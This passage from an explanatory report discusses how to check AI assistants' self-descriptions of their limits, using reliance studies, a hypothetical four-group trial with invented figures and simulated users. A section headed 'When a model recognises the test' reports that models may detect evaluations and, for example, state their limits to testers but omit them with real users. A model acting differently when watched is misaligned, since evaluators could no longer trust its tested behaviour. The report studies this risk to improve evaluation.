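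| "I often miss exclusions in flood policies." | Have an expert check 100 flood summaries and 100 others | The error rates are similar |
| Nothing about other policies | Use the same 200 summaries | The assistant often makes a mistake it never warns about |

The last row matters because a description can mislead by leaving out a limit, which a tester who checks only the assistant's statements would miss.

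The number of cases limits how precise a statement can be. If the expert checks 20 flood summaries and finds mistakes in eight, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 61%. Finding mistakes in 40 of 100 summaries would narrow the range to 31–50%. Twenty cases are enough to justify "I often miss exclusions" but not "I miss exclusions in four policies out of ten".

Any change to the model, system prompt, tools or documents can make a true statement false, so the deployer should repeat the check after each change, and also on a schedule in case the vendor makes an unannounced one. Software can rerun the permission tests overnight. Checking summaries takes an expert, although a set of policies with known exclusions would save much of the work. The insurer and the hotel could do all this, but the daughter couldn't, so the companion device's maker would have to.

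### When a model recognises the test

The accuracy check assumes the assistant behaves the same in tests as with users. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. It adds that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. An assistant might therefore state its limits carefully to testers and leave them out when talking to claims staff.

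It isn't clear how often this would happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Most of this research is about safety-related behaviour, and models may respond differently when the subject is a missing policy document.

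The insurer can reduce the problem by testing with past requests from staff instead of invented ones. It can also compare the test with ordinary use. If 90% of flood summaries carry a warning in the test but only 60% do in ordinary use, the test doesn't reflect how the assistant behaves at work. Someone would have to read work conversations to make this comparison, and staff should know that.

### Measuring reliance instead of accuracy

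In *Rel-A.I* (pronounced "rely"), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proposed evaluating language models by how people respond to them. Their method is a trivia game in which players either rely on an AI's unfinished answer or look the question up. Relying on the AI gains points if it is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking the question up scores nothing. Each of the three experiments had 50 players. Wang and Hu later repeated the game with simulated users.

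The effect of a phrase depended on what else the system had said. Players relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", about 5 percentage points less often when the system's other answers sounded certain than when they sounded unsure. A deployer that tests a warning in isolation could therefore misjudge its effect. The result also suggests that a warning stands out more when an assistant usually answers plainly, which is another reason to remove generic hedges. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring reliance again before releasing each new version of a system.

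REL-A.I. measures how people respond to wording, but not whether they can spot a mistake, because they never see the full answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) combines the same kind of measurement with the model's error rate:

over-reliance risk = rate of confident mistakes × rate at which people rely on confident answers

The average risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether those answers are right or wrong. This assumption is reasonable when people can't see the answer, but probably too pessimistic for a claims handler who can open the policy.

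Reliance is harder to measure when an assistant writes whole paragraphs. Much of the older research used systems that predict a single label, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *Tailored to you* (2026) used a more open task, in which participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten of the suggestions were impossible, and the study measured over-reliance by counting how many of these they submitted. An insurer could similarly leave details out of practice summaries on purpose and count how many of the omissions reach the finished letter.

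The experiment that comes closest to testing stated limits is *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), in which people read game-show transcripts and tried to detect lies with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and people didn't know how good it was, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned the adviser's quality. With a good adviser, this information made no difference. A trial in which the assistant is nearly always right could therefore find no benefit from a description that would help a great deal on harder tasks.

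### A trial with four groups

None of these studies shows whether self-description is especially useful to people who lack the purchaser's context. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of the insurer's claims staff the purchaser's briefing (the administrator's guide, the list of known problems and the relevant settings). Within each half, they would randomly give some staff an assistant that describes its limits and the rest one that doesn't.

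Everyone would see the same 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, as in the earlier insurance example. Where the assistant doesn't describe its limits, it could add a neutral sentence of about the same length, because longer answers can make people more confident. Researchers would then compare appropriate reliance across the groups. These results are invented:

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Appropriate reliance per 100 answers |
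|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no self-description | 65 | 3 | 68 |
| No briefing, self-description | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Briefing, no self-description | 64 | 11 | 75 |
| Briefing, self-description | 62 | 19 | 81 |

Self-description raises appropriate reliance by 12 among unbriefed staff and by 6 among briefed staff. The extra benefit to people without the purchaser's context is the difference between those gains:

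(80 − 68) − (81 − 75) = 12 − 6 = 6

The description also nearly replaces the briefing, since it shrinks the gap between briefed and unbriefed staff from 7 to 1. If both groups had gained 12, the description would still be worth having, but it would not have narrowed the gap. If only the briefed staff had gained, the wording would probably depend on something only purchasers know.

Detecting a difference between two gains takes many more people than detecting a single gain of the same size. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers would need about 90 people, split between two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 6 points. They would need about 350, split across four groups, for the same chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two gains. Few insurers can spare that many claims staff, so a vendor might have to run the trial across several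 customers.

Some staff won't read the briefing, just as few drivers in the AAA survey looked at the teaching material. Researchers should still compare everyone who received the briefing with everyone who didn't, because the people who read it may be the ones who would check answers anyway. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that people who accept AI assistance may likewise differ from people who decline it.

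This proposed trial varies what people know about the system. It does not vary whether they chose it, and no published trial appears to have done so. The closest is *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024), in which 216 people judged whether patients had heart disease and whether football teams had won. About half chose who had selected the information that the advising AI used: an algorithm, an expert or both together. The rest were assigned one of these options. The advice was identical in every case.

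Having the choice had no significant effect on whether people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs, but the estimate was imprecise. People who had a choice switched about 3 percentage points more often, and the data are consistent with anything from 4 points less to 9 points more. Kornowicz and Thommes also cite an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova in which choosing the training algorithm made people more accepting, but changing the inputs did not. Choosing a whole product might have a different effect from either.

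### Participants, time and stakes

Claims staff are the easiest secondhand users to study, because they use the assistant every day and an expert can compare their letters with the policies. Older relatives would have to take part with their families, so that researchers could use what the daughter actually saw as the briefing. They can't stage falls, but they can ask the parent what she would do after one and check whether she keeps her phone with her.

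A hotel guest may make only one relevant decision, such as whether to ring the front desk about a late checkout. With one yes-or-no result per guest, researchers would need more than 6,000 guests to detect the same difference of 6. A hotel chain could recruit that many, but a single hotel would do better to test only whether the description helps unbriefed guests, who make up nearly all of its guests.

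Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit, and they sometimes behave like other groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public rejected correct AI advice about identifying aircraft 45.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. But neither group was doing its usual work with a familiar assistant.

The trial should last several weeks, because the results could change in either direction. Staff may stop noticing the warnings, which would reduce the gain from self-description. Unbriefed staff may learn some of the limits through use, and briefed staff may forget what they read, so the briefing's advantage could also fade. Researchers should report the first and last weeks separately and record which version of the model each person used.

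People may also behave differently when more is at stake. Points in REL-A.I. did not affect anyone's pay, whereas a claims handler's mistake can cost a policyholder money. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), the share of people who preferred no AI was 26 percentage points higher when it would act for them than when it would only advise them. Results from a trial of an assistant that drafts letters may therefore not apply well to one that sends them. If the trial uses real claims, a colleague should review each letter before it goes out, so that nobody loses money because of the trial.

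Researchers also need to look for harm from underuse. In the invented results, self-description leads unbriefed staff to accept 15 fewer wrong answers but reject three more right ones. That is a good trade if each needless rejection wastes ten minutes, but it might be a bad one where people are already too wary. People seem to have been too wary in the aircraft experiment, where both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

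A score per 100 answers also leaves out the questions people never ask. If the parent hears about the companion device's limits and switches it off, it gives no more answers to score, but she loses her medicine reminders. Researchers should therefore record how much people use the system and what they do instead of using it.

### Simulated users as stand-ins

Repeating a trial with hundreds of people after every update would be slow and expensive, so developers often use language models to simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators tended to give all their details at once and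 were too cooperative, so the AI agent succeeded more often with them than with people. A hotel that tested its assistant this way would probably overestimate how well the assistant serves tired guests who leave out details.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulator moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The average gap between simulated and real success rates also varied by dialect, from 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English to 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A deployer could therefore conclude that a description works for everyone when it works mainly for the people the simulator resembles.

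A simulated secondhand user may also draw on knowledge that a real one lacks. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations and had models write the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. The main simulator, a GPT model, objected after 27.1% of each kind. Its objections depended more on whether the chatbot was right. When replies challenged the user's view, the simulator objected after 21% of correct replies and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users.

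A simulated claims handler might therefore reject a faulty summary that a real one would accept, which would make the description seem unnecessary. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to challenges more as people do, but they also objected more when the chatbot was wrong. Telling the main simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced the effect of the chatbot's correctness by about a quarter.

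For the four-group trial, a simulator would have to reproduce the effect of the briefing and the description, not just give realistic answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three language models on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the statistical models. An error that large could easily hide or reverse a difference of 6 points.

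The language models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. However, the older models' errors were largest for what people did rather than what they believed, and the proposed trial is about what people do. Wang and Hu found a similar weakness in simulated reliance. Their best simulator misjudged the differences between subjects, such as maths and law, by an average of 8.3 percentage points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points.

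Other evidence is more favourable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated with the real effects at about 0.85–0.94. GPT-4 was good at ranking the effects by size, but the correlation would have been just as high if every prediction had been doubled. Such predictions might be good enough for choosing which of ten wordings to test on people, but not for estimating how much the chosen wording helps.

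*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) analyses how changing what a simulated user sees can also change who the model simulating that user is imagining. If the assistant's reply includes a warning, the model might play a more cautious handler than it otherwise would. Researchers would then be comparing different people as well as different replies.

Researchers can find out how far to trust a simulator by running it beside a human trial. *PRISM-X* (2026) did this for personalised models, using each participant's profile to create a simulated twin. In the four-group trial, twins of the claims staff would receive the same briefings and replies as the staff. If the twins also gained about 12 without the briefing and 6 with it, the insurer could use them to test small changes in wording. It would need to test with people again after a change of model or a new kind of work.
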